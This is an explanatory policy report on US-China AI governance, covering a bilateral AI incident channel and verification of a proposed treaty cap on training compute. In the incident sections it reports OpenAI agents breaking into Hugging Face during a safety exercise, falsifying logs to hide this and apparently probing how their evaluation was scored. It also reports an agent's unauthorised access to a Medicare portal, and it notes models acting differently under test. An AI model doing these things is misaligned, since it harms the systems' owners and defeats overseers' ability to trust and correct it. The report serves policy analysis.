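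Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former US officials argue the talks also give Washington valuable insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. China presumably gains similar insight into the United States, so which side learns more depends on who asks better questions and who reveals more in answering.

An empty dialogue can still do harm if officials mistake it for progress, so each round should have a small task that outsiders can confirm was done. In the first round, the governments could exchange written descriptions of how they test for a single dangerous ability, and publish a definition of "super intelligence" that both accept. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they could put the Shenzhen understanding on military AI into a joint text. If Bessent has described the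 understanding correctly, this should take only a sentence or two, and a refusal by either side would also be informative.

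## The channel for reporting AI incidents

On 25 September 2026 the White House announced that the United States and China had "agreed to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". China's State Council published almost the same sentence the next day, with "AI" instead of "SI", according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

### What the agreement leaves open

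Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House text does not define an incident. Before the summit, American officials had proposed an alert system for incidents that threaten national security, a fairly narrow category. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asks whether the term covers a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and who would staff each end of the line. The published text also doesn't specify what information a caller has to disclose or how the other government must protect that information.

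In his speech of 10 November, Bessent added that the channel would let each country promptly notify the other of serious incidents involving its own models, according to the Azerbaijani news agency Report, which quotes the official text. This makes the developer's home country responsible for reporting, which makes sense for an agent that OpenAI runs on its own servers but works poorly for open-weight models. If a criminal in a third country used a downloaded copy of Kimi K3 to attack an American hospital, Moonshot couldn't see the attack and Beijing would have nothing to report.

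Public accounts of the Shenzhen summit, held nine days later, mention no new terms for the channel, and neither government seems to have named the office that would answer a call.

### A proposal for a standing dialogue

The most developed design comes from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend a permanent body, AIRID for short, with four functions:

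- agreeing on definitions and categories of AI risks and incidents
- routinely sharing information on risks, incidents and each country's own rules
- setting procedures for notifying each other of an incident
- consulting after an incident and reviewing what happened.

A coordinating group led by appointed representatives would run the channel, as in the Strategic and Economic Dialogue that earlier US administrations held with China. Subgroups would bring in technical officials, companies and cybersecurity specialists, on both the civilian and the military side. Existing defence channels would handle military AI in the physical world, such as drones. Godek and Elmgren propose introducing these arrangements in phases. It makes sense to agree on definitions early, because an official can't decide whether to call without knowing what counts as an incident.

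*A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, an earlier and more modest IAPS sketch by Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh, proposes a voluntary line for notices and technical information, with no enforceable commitments. The State Department could host the American end with technical support from CAISI, the US testing body. The Chinese foreign ministry and the CAC, the main AI regulator, could do the same in Beijing. The State Department already runs the American end of the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, which has a diplomat as director and a senior military officer as deputy. An AI version could pair a diplomat with a deputy from CAISI.

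### The naval agreement behind it

AIRID's format comes from the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA), which the two countries signed in 1998 to avoid confrontations between their warships and aircraft, according to The Washington Times (2024). The MMCA is a series of meetings rather than a hotline. Officers discuss recent encounters at sea and in the air, and check how well both sides have followed their agreed rules of behaviour.

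Its record is uneven. The working group met in Honolulu in April 2024 for the first time since December 2021 (Clark, *U.S., Chinese military officials resume talks on operational safety*). China had suspended the talks in 2022 over high-level American contacts with Taiwan; both a working group and the annual plenary met later in 2024 (South China Morning Post). U.S. Indo-Pacific Command (2025) announced a meeting in Shanghai that April, and another took place in Honolulu in November (DVIDS, *The United States Indo-Pacific Command hosted representatives from the People's Liberation Army*, 2025). The most recent was in Hawaii in May 2026 (The Standard, *Chinese US militaries hold candid talks on air and maritime safety*).

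The MMCA is therefore good evidence that rivals can keep a narrow technical forum going for decades and revive it after a break of more than two years, but weaker evidence that such a forum prevents accidents. In the week the talks resumed, a senior American military official told CNN (2024) that unsafe behaviour between the two countries' aircraft had already declined. The decline came while the MMCA was suspended, so something else must have caused it, perhaps the summit between Biden and Xi the previous November.

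### The unanswered call

The MMCA reviews encounters afterwards. For crises, the two militaries have the Defense Telephone Link. When a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in 2023, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin tried to reach his counterpart over the link, but the Chinese military did not connect the call, according to Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat. Kimmel thinks a hotline could go unused in the same way after a politically sensitive AI incident.

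The balloon resembles an AI incident more closely than a near-collision between ships does. An object from one country had entered the other, China said it was a civilian airship blown off course, and the United States had to judge whether the intrusion was deliberate. China was best placed to explain the intrusion but didn't answer.

Elmgren and Koh report that calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline went unanswered after NATO bombed China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again after an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan in 2001. Calls on the Defense Telephone Link also require 48 hours' notice, so it would be too slow for many emergencies even if both sides wanted to talk.

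Elmgren and Koh want civilian agencies to host the AI channel, since military contacts are often the first to be suspended in a dispute. This would probably help, but only to a degree, because disputes can disrupt civilian contacts too. After Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022, China suspended talks on climate change and law enforcement as well as military talks.

### How agents differ from ships

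An AI agent may reach its target through rented servers in a third country, so the victim may see an intruder without knowing who sent it. In a naval encounter, by contrast, a destroyer flies a flag and both crews know at once that they have met. Tsinghua University's centre for international security (CISS) warns that governments could easily mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for intentional escalation. Christopher LaRoche, an American researcher quoted in The Straits Times, says it is unclear how China or the United States would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

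A navy can also order a captain to report a near miss. But private companies run most advanced AI agents, and a government may know nothing about an incident until the company involved reports it.

AI agents can enter hundreds of systems in the time it takes two ships to approach each other, but finding out whose agents they were can take much longer. In July 2026, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing website, during a safety exercise. VOA, citing Reuters, says they tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out.

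Attribution therefore took a week from the end of the attack, even though both companies were American and OpenAI had access to its own records. It took longer to establish why the agents attacked. METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, reported on 26 August that the agents seemed mainly to have been trying to learn how their evaluation was scored. A government that had to decide whether it was under attack could not have waited six weeks for that explanation.

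An incident channel therefore has to carry incomplete messages. In the first call, one country might report only that an intruder is active in a hospital network and ask whether the other country recognises it. "We don't know yet, and will update you in six hours" would be a useful answer, as long as the update arrives.

### If the Medicare portal had been Chinese

An OpenAI agent reportedly gained unauthorised access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June 2026. The Australian government learned of it on 10 September, 84 days later. Australia is an American ally, so nobody was likely to mistake the intrusion for an act of war. That mistake might have been more likely if the portal had belonged to China's health insurance system. The incident channel, if it had already existed, could have been used to report the intrusion to the Chinese government.

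1. **Someone has to notice.** Either OpenAI finds the access in its records or the portal's operators see it in theirs. The 84 days combine any time before OpenAI noticed with the time before the government heard. A reporting rule can shorten only the second part, so companies would also have to monitor their agents well enough to spot an intrusion.

2. **OpenAI has to tell Washington.** No channel between governments can carry information that neither government has. If OpenAI reports nothing, the American official at the desk has nothing to pass on.

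3. **Washington has to decide whether the incident counts.** The experts' suggestions give different answers here. Paul Triolo told VOA that a likely trigger would be an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country, which would include the portal. Kyle Chan expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital, which would probably exclude it. Elmgren and Koh's definition requires danger to life or property that calls for an urgent, large-scale response, and this would probably exclude it too.

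4. **Washington has to notify Beijing.** The notice would need to give the time of the access and the system affected, and say whether the agent was still active and what OpenAI had done to stop it. The Chinese official who receives it needs a way to reach the portal's operators quickly, and enough technical knowledge to explain the problem to them.

5. **Beijing has to check and reply.** Its technicians would compare the American account with their own records and ask about anything that didn't match. Later the two sides could review why the agent had entered the portal and whether it had entered others.

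The scenario becomes dangerous if China notices the intrusion first. Suppose the portal's operators find it on day 20 and trace it to American servers. Chinese officials call the State Department, which truthfully replies that it knows of no such incident. On day 84, OpenAI discloses the intrusion. Chinese officials would have to conclude either that Washington had lied or that it did not know what American companies' agents were doing in Chinese government systems. Either conclusion would make them less likely to believe the next reply. A channel without domestic incident reporting could therefore do some harm, because it gives governments a formal way to offer assurances they can't support.

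### Duties to report at home

No federal law explicitly requires American AI companies to report safety incidents to the government, according to *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, a commentary in the Slovenian newspaper *Delo*. Some states have passed reporting laws, but federal bills have stalled in Congress. The White House Accord, a voluntary safety agreement that leading companies signed in September 2026, commits them to finding and fixing safety problems but sets no deadline and does not require them to notify a regulator. A presidential task force, the Super Intelligence Force, is working on ways to report breaches and hacks to the government, though it has no regulatory powers.

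China has more authority over its companies, but several agencies share it. Delo adds that many of the strongest technical experts work in institutes that can't demand a company's internal logs. The Hugging Face attack happened during an internal exercise, and China's chatbot rules don't cover in-house work, so a similar accident at a Chinese laboratory could easily fall outside them. Beijing takes the possibility of such accidents seriously, and its 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics.

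A workable reporting duty needs a clear starting point and a short deadline. Suppose a law required a company to report within 72 hours of concluding that its agent had probably entered someone else's system, and gave the government one more day to notify the other country. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI would have had to report by 23 July, and the foreign government would have heard by 24 July, eleven days after the attack ended. If OpenAI had identified its agent as quickly in the Medicare case, the affected government would have heard by 29 June instead of 10 September. The June date may be optimistic, because Hugging Face knew it was under attack and said so publicly, which presumably sped up OpenAI's search.

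The threshold for reporting incidents should also be lower domestically than internationally. Wei and Heim, researchers at RAND and the Centre for the Governance of AI, define incidents to include events that could have caused harm but didn't. In their framework, who reports, to whom, and under what enforcement are chosen separately for each system. A government could collect near misses from its own companies, learn what normal accidents look like, and share only the serious incidents internationally.

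Elmgren and Koh accept that reporting is underdeveloped in both countries but would start building the channel now, because domestic systems could take too long to mature. Starting now is reasonable if the first messages are drills and routine exchanges. It would be risky for either government to promise prompt notice of every serious incident before it can require its companies to report them.

### Objections, and what a design can do about them

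Too many false alarms would teach officials to ignore the channel. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country's companies record 1,000 odd agent events a year, of which 5 are serious. A screening rule that catches 90 percent of the serious events and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest would produce about 54 warnings, of which only 4 or 5 were real. If a specialist then reviewed each one and dismissed nine out of ten false warnings without dismissing any real ones, about half of the remaining ten would be real. The review takes time, so urgent cases need a separate route. The thresholds might look like this:

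- a written notice within three days if an agent entered a system in the other country but the company has stopped it
- a call within an hour if the agent is still active, or if it has disrupted a hospital, a bank or the power supply
- immediate contact between leaders if it has affected nuclear command and control, as Melanie Sisson of Brookings suggests.

The Medicare case would fall into the first group, provided that OpenAI had stopped the agent. Each message should also state how confident the sender is, so that senders can give an early warning without waiting for proof.

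The channel could also help either country gather intelligence on the other. A Chinese notice about an intruder would reveal how quickly China detects intruders, and an American notice could reveal what an unreleased model can do. Triolo expects the channel's durability to depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. A fixed form with spaces for the basic facts, and none for model weights, prompts or raw logs, would limit the problem. Elmgren and Koh suggest building the form from existing templates, such as the OECD's reporting framework, and would keep attribution and intelligence exchange off the channel.

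Software flaws are harder to report because the victim needs to know which flaw the agent used, but the same flaw may exist in thousands of other systems. The sender could warn the software's maker first and give the other government a short description of how to block the attack. The recipient should have to acknowledge a message but not answer questions about its own defences. Otherwise, a country could send invented incidents to see how the other reacts.

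Some Americans worry that Beijing would demand concessions for taking part, as it has with earlier mechanisms. Elmgren and Koh think the best protection is for both governments to believe they need the channel. This view has some support in China. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, cites the growing number of incidents with frontier systems and argues for practical cooperation alongside competition. A channel that only carries messages should also be acceptable to the White House, whose science adviser, Michael Kratsios, says dialogue must not drift toward global governance.

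The hardest objection to answer is that the channel might go unused in a crisis, given what happened in 2023. Regular drills would at least show whether the line works. Once a month, one desk could send an unannounced test incident and expect the other to acknowledge it within an hour. A missed drill would reveal a broken procedure, or a political decision not to respond, before anyone's safety depended on the line. Staffing one desk around the clock, 168 hours a week, takes at least five people. That is a small cost, though CAISI's annual budget for all its work is only about $15 million, according to Delo.

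Routine messages would also help, by giving the desks work between emergencies. They could include notices about flaws in open-source software, which both countries use. Kimmel asked seven former American officials, a very small sample, to rate twelve topics for a government dialogue. They gave only two a better than even chance of productive talks, and one of those was using new AI models to fix flaws in open-source software.

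The channel should also accept written messages, which arrive even if no one answers a call. A written message would have let Austin deliver the American account in 2023, although it couldn't have made the Chinese military explain the balloon. A formal agreement with set renewal dates would protect the channel from changes of government, which the Geneva dialogue did not survive, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. None of these measures can force a government to report an embarrassing incident. The best incentive may be that the other country will often find the intrusion anyway, and will find an early notice much easier to believe than an explanation given after an accusation.

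## Checking compliance with a limit on large training runs

An incident channel only works if governments choose to use it, but a treaty limiting AI development would need checks that work even when a government has something to hide. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the American non-profit MIRI, is one of the most detailed drafts of such a treaty. It proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop anyone from building superintelligence, by which the researchers mean AI far more capable than people.

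The draft is motivated by the fear that superintelligence built with current methods would cause human extinction. It is a useful test case even for people who doubt this, because any limit on training raises the same problem of how two rivals would check each other's compliance.

### What the draft forbids and requires

The draft, published in November 2025, counts the operations used to train a model and sets three thresholds:

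- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP.
- Nobody may put more than 10^23 FLOP into further training of an existing model.
- Anyone planning a run above 10^22 FLOP must report it first and show inspectors the code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing, and it may use only techniques on an approved list.

Smaller runs need no report. Developers have already exceeded the main limit. DeepSeek used about 3×10^24 FLOP to train V3, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10^24. People could keep using those models. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so they limit the number of operations, which can be counted.

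The draft would also require any linked group of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a declared facility. Each government would have 120 days to find such groups, move them into these facilities and hand over a register of the chips' locations and serial numbers. It would have to update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified that they had been destroyed.

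### How large a site could break the limit?

The size of the site that inspectors have to find depends on how long the training run lasts. If a chip can do 10^15 operations a second, roughly the speed of an H100 on 16-bit numbers, and training uses 40 percent of that, it does about 3.5×10^19 useful operations a day. A run of 10^24 operations then takes about 29,000 chip-days, which is 29 days for 1,000 chips, 290 days for 100 chips, or five years for 16.

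DeepSeek's figures suggest that this is about right, since the chip-hours it reported for V3 work out at about 39,000 chip-days for each 10^24 operations. Scher and colleagues assume faster 8-bit calculations and 50 percent utilisation, so they estimate that 16 H100s would reach the limit in two years. On the same assumptions, 1,000 H100s would take 12 days.

A site with 1,000 chips is small by the industry's standards. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), which compares eight proposals for enforcing AI agreements, estimates that 10,000 H100s draw about 10 megawatts, so a 1,000-chip site would draw about 1 megawatt. Satellites can reliably find sites above 10 megawatts but may miss smaller ones. The draft therefore requires governments to find sites a tenth of the size that satellites can reliably detect, or a hundredth if the violator is willing to wait ten months.

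A higher limit would be much easier to check. Of the eight proposals, one sets its ban at 10^25 FLOP and two at 10^27, while four specify no threshold. By the same calculation, breaking a limit of 10^25 in a month takes 10,000 chips, about as many as there are in the smallest site that satellites can be expected to find, while breaking a limit of 10^27 takes a million. But a higher limit also allows much more capable models, possibly including the ones the treaty is meant to prevent.

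Better algorithms weaken any limit the governments choose. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. The table shows the effect of that rate on a model that needs 10^24 FLOP to train when the agreement starts, if chips don't improve.

| Years after the start | FLOP needed for the same ability | Chips for a 29-day run | Power |
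|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1×10^24 | 1,000 | 1,000 kW |
| 1 | 3.3×10^23 | 333 | 330 kW |
| 2 | 1.1×10^23 | 111 | 110 kW |
| 3 | 3.7×10^22 | 37 | 37 kW |
| 4 | 1.2×10^22 | 12 | 12 kW |

After four years, someone could train the forbidden model on 12 chips, too few to require a declared facility. A few months later, the run would require less than 10^22 FLOP, so it would not have to be reported either.

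If the coalition kept lowering the thresholds, it would eventually have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider wrong and perhaps impossible. Any lasting reduction would also need approval from both the US and Chinese governments. The coalition's technical director could change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days without that approval.

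The draft therefore also bans research that would greatly reduce the computation needed to train general-purpose models, along with work on better AI chips. If the ban cut progress from threefold to 1.5-fold a year, the hundredfold fall from 10^24 to 10^22 would take about eleven years instead of four. Such a ban would be hard to enforce, because researchers don't need a data centre until they try an algorithm at scale. The draft suggests interviewing researchers and tracking where they work, which could involve tens of thousands of people. A single discovery could also undo years of restraint. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven.

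The research ban is probably the hardest part of the draft to defend in a free society, but without it the training limit would soon stop working.

### Finding the chips

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks: stopping misuse of monitored chips, bringing every new chip under monitoring, and finding existing chips that governments or companies have hidden. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the threshold falls. The proposals they compared focus more on monitored chips.

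New chips are easier to track because so few companies can make them. ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, three companies make high-bandwidth memory, and TSMC in Taiwan produces almost all advanced processors. If inspectors couldn't monitor a factory, the coalition would stop it from making AI chips. China's growing domestic supply chain complicates this, since Beijing would have to open Huawei's suppliers to American inspectors. Taiwan couldn't easily sign as a state, but it already accepts international nuclear inspections without belonging to the nuclear treaty. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for chips.

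The research organisation Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten, who cite this data, think investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. About 1,000 of those chips at one site would be enough to break the draft's limit in a month.

Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch has located facilities that hold about 15 percent of the chips, though it looked only for large sites. In a separate project, a program that searched satellite images for data centres found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. This was a single study using public data, and intelligence agencies can presumably do better. They would need to do better, because Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that a government could conceal sites of 10,000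 chips or more.

Scher and colleagues are similarly doubtful about small sites. They consider 100,000 chips easy to find, 1,000 uncertain and fewer than 100 quite difficult. Instead of a single deadline, they suggest governments could declare the largest sites within 10 days and sites above 10,000 chips over the next 30 days. This would suit the inspectors but also give a dishonest government more time to move chips.

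Inspectors could check the registers by sampling. If 1,000 of a site's 100,000 declared chips were missing, inspecting 300 at random would give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one gap. If the same 1,000 were missing from a worldwide register of 20 million, inspectors would need to check about 60,000. The smaller the share of chips diverted, the more inspectors have to check. Location checks built for exported chips could replace some visits, but they wouldn't show what a chip is doing.

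### Six layers of verification

The fullest guide to checking what chips are doing is *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (July 2025). They say a checker has to establish four things: that developers did what they declared, that the declared work was allowed, that the declared chips did nothing else, and that there are no large undeclared groups of chips. A violator will look for the weakest of these four checks, so strong evidence on the other three doesn't help much.

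The paper proposes six layers of verification, each meant to cover all four points. It draws on a literature review, the researchers' own analysis and 18 expert interviews, so its readiness ratings are informed judgements rather than test results. It had not been peer reviewed.

| Layer | What the checker observes | What it could detect | Risk to secrets | Readiness in mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
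| Security features in chips | Signed records of the code, data and models used | False or missing declarations | Low if the security works, very high if it fails | Early versions on sale, probably hackable |
| Network taps | Samples of data passing between chips | Work that differs from the declaration | High unless a sealed device does the analysis | Strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
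| Analog sensors | Power use, heat and electromagnetic signals | Chips doing more work than declared | Low from the readings, higher when checkers rerun the work | Analysis methods incomplete |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Any violation that staff know about | Moderate, limited by narrow rules on what they may report | Could start soon, reliability unclear |
| Interviews | Answers and contradictions | Any violation that staff reveal by mistake | Moderate, limited by agreed questions | Could start soon, reliability unclear |
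| National intelligence | Human sources, intercepted signals and computer systems | Hidden sites and false declarations | High, because the other side can't control collection | In use already, hard for others to verify |

Security features in chips would give the most precise evidence. Each chip would start only with approved software, which would record every job and sign the record with a secret key. A related technique, confidential computing, lets an inspector run an agreed test on encrypted material and see only the result. An American inspector could then learn that a Chinese training run had stayed below 10^24 FLOP without seeing the model.

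Using chips to check compliance would require each government to trust hardware designed or operated by the other side. Beijing already suspects American chips of containing hidden controls, and Washington would be unlikely to accept Huawei's assurances about its own. Hardware security also has a poor record. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a highly certified Intel security module. Flaws in hardware usually can't be repaired after manufacture, and replacing 4 million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

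**Network taps** avoid some of this because they are separate devices that both sides can examine. They copy a random sample of the traffic between chips, and a secured computer compares it with the declared work. But the most useful traffic passes through parts that are often proprietary or packaged with the chips, so manufacturers would have to redesign those parts.

Analog sensors that measure electricity use could work with existing chips. A checker would rerun random segments of the declared training on a separate computer to see whether the results roughly matched, then use the sensor readings to see whether the declared work explained all the electricity used. The checker would supply and secure the separate computer so that nobody could fake a result, and the country under inspection would control what left the room housing it so that nobody could steal the model.

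Even a small measurement error could hide a violation. If sensors can account for the work of a 100,000-chip site to within 1 percent, the unexplained 1 percent equals the work of 1,000 chips, enough to break the draft's limit in a month. Baker and colleagues accept that sensors and taps are best suited to rules where a small undeclared share of computing does little harm.

The six-layer scheme was designed to catch violations that use thousands of chips over several months. By the earlier calculation, 3,000 chips running for three months would do about 9×10^24 operations, nine times the limit in MIRI's draft. All six layers could therefore work as intended and still miss a smaller run that breaks the limit.

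**The three personnel layers** rely on large projects being hard to keep secret. Developers' papers list 287 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. In a whistleblower programme, employees could see some of what their company had declared and would regularly meet inspectors in person, which would make it harder to silence them. Interviewers might notice contradictions even if nobody wanted to talk. Baker and colleagues say better lie detectors would help but don't recommend developing them, because governments could easily abuse them.

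A government can make whistleblowing less likely by using a small, loyal team. A run of 10^24 FLOP needs far fewer people than GPT-4 did, and the number will fall further as AI takes over more of the research. Whistleblowing is also riskier in some countries than others. A Chinese engineer would need a good deal of courage to report a secret state project to an American.

Intelligence agencies can start monitoring without the other side's permission and could do the most to find hidden training sites. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies. But a government may be unwilling to reveal how it knows about a violation, and other countries then have to decide whether to believe it.

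Having six layers helps most if they fail for different reasons. To illustrate with invented odds, if each layer independently had a 50 percent chance of catching a violation, all six would miss it less than 2 percent of the time. If a small team defeated all three personnel layers, the remaining three would miss it 12.5 percent of the time. It is therefore risky to count layers without asking whether one trick could defeat several.

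The checker will also face unclear evidence, such as a site that used slightly more power than its declared work explains. Baker and colleagues propose that the checker first ask for clarification, then investigate more closely, and only later demand a temporary shutdown or impose partial penalties. This order seems right, because a false accusation could end the agreement, just as a violation could.

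### Inspectors as a substitute for new technology

Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that physical access can often make up for missing technology. If nobody trusts a chip to report its own location, inspectors can visit the data centre, count the chips and install cameras to check that nobody removes any. They could do this immediately if governments let them in.

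Access can also make it easier to control how people use the chips. Scher and Thiergart favour limiting the connections between groups of chips. For example, inspectors could allow fast links within a group of 128 chips but only a slow connection to the outside. Developers could still use the group to answer users' questions, because sending text requires very little data. The group would be hard to use in a large training run, however, because the chips in such a run must repeatedly exchange updates to the whole model.

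Suppose a model has 100 billion parameters and each update uses two bytes per parameter. Sending one full update over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would take about 27 minutes, so a run with 50,000 updates would spend two and a half years on transfers alone. Inspectors could check the cables without reading any code, so this method would reveal fewer secrets than most other methods. But developers keep finding ways to train with less communication, so the coalition would have to revise the limit regularly.

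The draft also uses physical access as its last resort. If inspectors can't tell whether a site's operators are obeying the rules, the operators must switch the chips off, and inspectors must confirm that the chips stay off. This is crude but fairly reliable at a known site. But it could halt a hospital's AI service or a company's main product while experts argue over a sensor reading.

I think Scher and Thiergart are right about the technology, but their solution replaces a technical problem with a political one. A government that won't allow a sealed sensor in its data centre is unlikely to accept foreign inspectors. Military and intelligence sites would be the hardest cases. The draft allows more automated checks and less foreign access there, which is sensible but would give each side a reason to suspect those sites most. Inspectors also can't check a site that nobody has found.

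### What anyone has built or tried

Baker and colleagues describe the nearest thing to a field trial, a pilot in which UK AISI, the British testing institute, worked with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. UK AISI used existing confidential computing to run safety evaluations without exposing sensitive material. This suggests that the basic method can work. It is much weaker evidence that the method would resist a government trying to cheat, since the partners wanted the pilot to succeed. The pilot also tested the evaluation of a model, not the measurement of a training run's size.

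Developers have also released a limited, open-source version of the signed certificates that show how a model was trained. An honest developer can use the certificates to support its claims, but a complete system must also prevent a dishonest developer from failing to report a training run.

Work on more secure devices is at an earlier stage. The best-known proposal, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), would attach a tamper-resistant processor to an AI chip to check or restrict its work. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that engineers could probably design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. Funding has been small for equipment that might have to withstand attacks by a major power's intelligence services. Funders granted $4.1 million for research on these devices in 2024 and announced another $2 million to $10 million in 2025 for hardware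 mechanisms more broadly.

In July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten wrote that researchers had proposed ways to monitor known chips and track new ones but had not finalised them. Their comparison assumes that these methods work and does not cover how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement, which is the hardest part of the case considered here.

### Chinese proposals for verifiable safety

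Some Chinese researchers also want proof instead of promises, as the scientists' statements from Venice and Shanghai showed. Dong (2026), of Tsinghua University's centre for international security, goes further in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*. Dong argues that the two countries should build technical checks while they still distrust each other, instead of following the usual advice to build trust first and cooperate later.

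Dong argues that both governments have reason to want independent checks. Beijing can't separate American safety evaluations from the interests of the American companies whose closed models they are based on, and Washington gets little reassurance from a Chinese promise that outsiders can't check. Dong therefore proposes tests that third parties can repeat before a model's release, covering abilities such as writing attack code and deceiving people. After release, tamper-evident records would show which model ran, what tools it used and what it did.

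Dong also says that modern cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. This may be true of simple claims, but it is too optimistic for a large training run, because a proof is only as reliable as the chips that produce the records. Baker and colleagues expect that a capable state could defeat the security of current chips.

These ideas overlap with the RAND layers on secrecy and tamper-proof records, but they support a different kind of agreement. Dong doesn't propose a training limit, a register of chips or foreign inspectors in data centres. Beijing would probably find tests of released models much easier to accept than these measures. An accurate chip register would show Washington which restricted chips had reached China, and a compute limit would stop Chinese developers from catching up through larger training runs.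 Dong is an academic, so the article doesn't commit the government to anything, but it shows that a Chinese expert can publicly support strict outside checks while accusing Washington of using safety for industrial policy.

### How far the nuclear comparison goes

Most of these proposals are modeled on arms control, which shows that rivals can accept intrusive checks. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1974 to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, a numerical cap much like a compute threshold. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles let inspectors monitor former missile factories continuously and weigh or sometimes X-ray the vehicles that left. Today the IAEA routinely carries out continuous monitoring of industrial sites, using more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals.

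The supply chains for nuclear weapons and AI models are also somewhat alike, because both include a scarce physical input that inspectors can concentrate on. A country can't easily build a bomb without enriched uranium or plutonium, and it can't train a leading model without large numbers of specialised chips.

Past treaties also left out activities that nobody could check. The 1963 test ban, for example, didn't cover underground explosions because they were too hard to detect. Negotiators of an AI agreement could likewise start with a threshold high enough to verify and lower it as detection improves. But better algorithms cut the compute needed to reach a given capability about threefold each year, while the plutonium needed for a bomb doesn't shrink at anything like that rate. A forbidden model would therefore become easier to hide each year.

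The comparison also fails in other ways. Instruments in another country can detect an underground nuclear explosion because it shakes the ground, but they can't detect a training run. Inspectors can watch a factory gate for missiles, but a finished model can leave a data centre as a file. Most AI chips belong to private companies that use them for ordinary business, so inspections would affect far more people than they do at missile bases. Dong adds that AI models change quickly and may behave differently when they recognise a test.

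The two kinds of treaty also differ in how much failure they can tolerate. The nuclear non-proliferation treaty has probably kept the number of nuclear states down, even though India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and North Korea left. Scher and colleagues believe that a single superintelligence built outside their agreement could be as dangerous as a large nuclear war. If they are right, a success rate considered good in nuclear policy would be too low here. If they overestimate the danger, an imperfect treaty could still be useful, because delaying most violators would give governments time to prepare defences.

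### Why work on verification before there is a deal?

Neither government wants such a limit. Trump opposes global rules on AI, and Chinese officials have objected to the idea of a slowdown. Scher and colleagues themselves say the political will doesn't exist. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, so the US government has little reason to go first. China has little reason to accept a limit that would preserve American companies' advantage in computing power.

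Supporters of verification research reply that the work has to start before governments agree, because it takes years and a crisis could change governments' minds much faster. Baker and colleagues point to the cooperation that followed the Cuban Missile Crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years to develop chip security that would work against a state that feared being caught. If a serious AI accident persuaded both presidents to act next year, they would have inspectors, informants and intelligence agencies, but few reliable technical tools.

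This is a good argument for research, though it doesn't show that the draft's limit is wise or enforceable. Both governments could support the research and still reject the treaty. The same tools could show that a company had run a required safety test, or that a foreign customer was using American chips only for permitted work. Baker and colleagues suggest that checks on how exported chips are used could replace some of the bans on selling them to whole countries, which would interest chip companies as well as treaty supporters.

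Critics have a stronger point about abuse. Whoever runs a system that records what every large data centre does would learn a great deal, and the draft would let the American and Chinese governments jointly disable chips remotely. Scher and colleagues reply that the present race could give far more power to the few people who control a superintelligence. The inspection system would still need safeguards. Baker and colleagues would limit checks to very large computing projects, keep sensitive material encrypted and require several parties to approve any enforcement.

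They recommend building prototypes and running pilots, then asking the best available security experts to try to break them, and manufacturing only the designs that withstand the attacks. The United States and China could try this without accepting any limit on training. They could put a few hundred older chips in a third country such as Singapore. One side would run a mix of declared and undeclared jobs, and the other would try to tell them apart. The chips would hold no valuable models, so a failure would do little harm and would show both governments what their inspectors can't yet detect.

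## China's World AI Cooperation Organization

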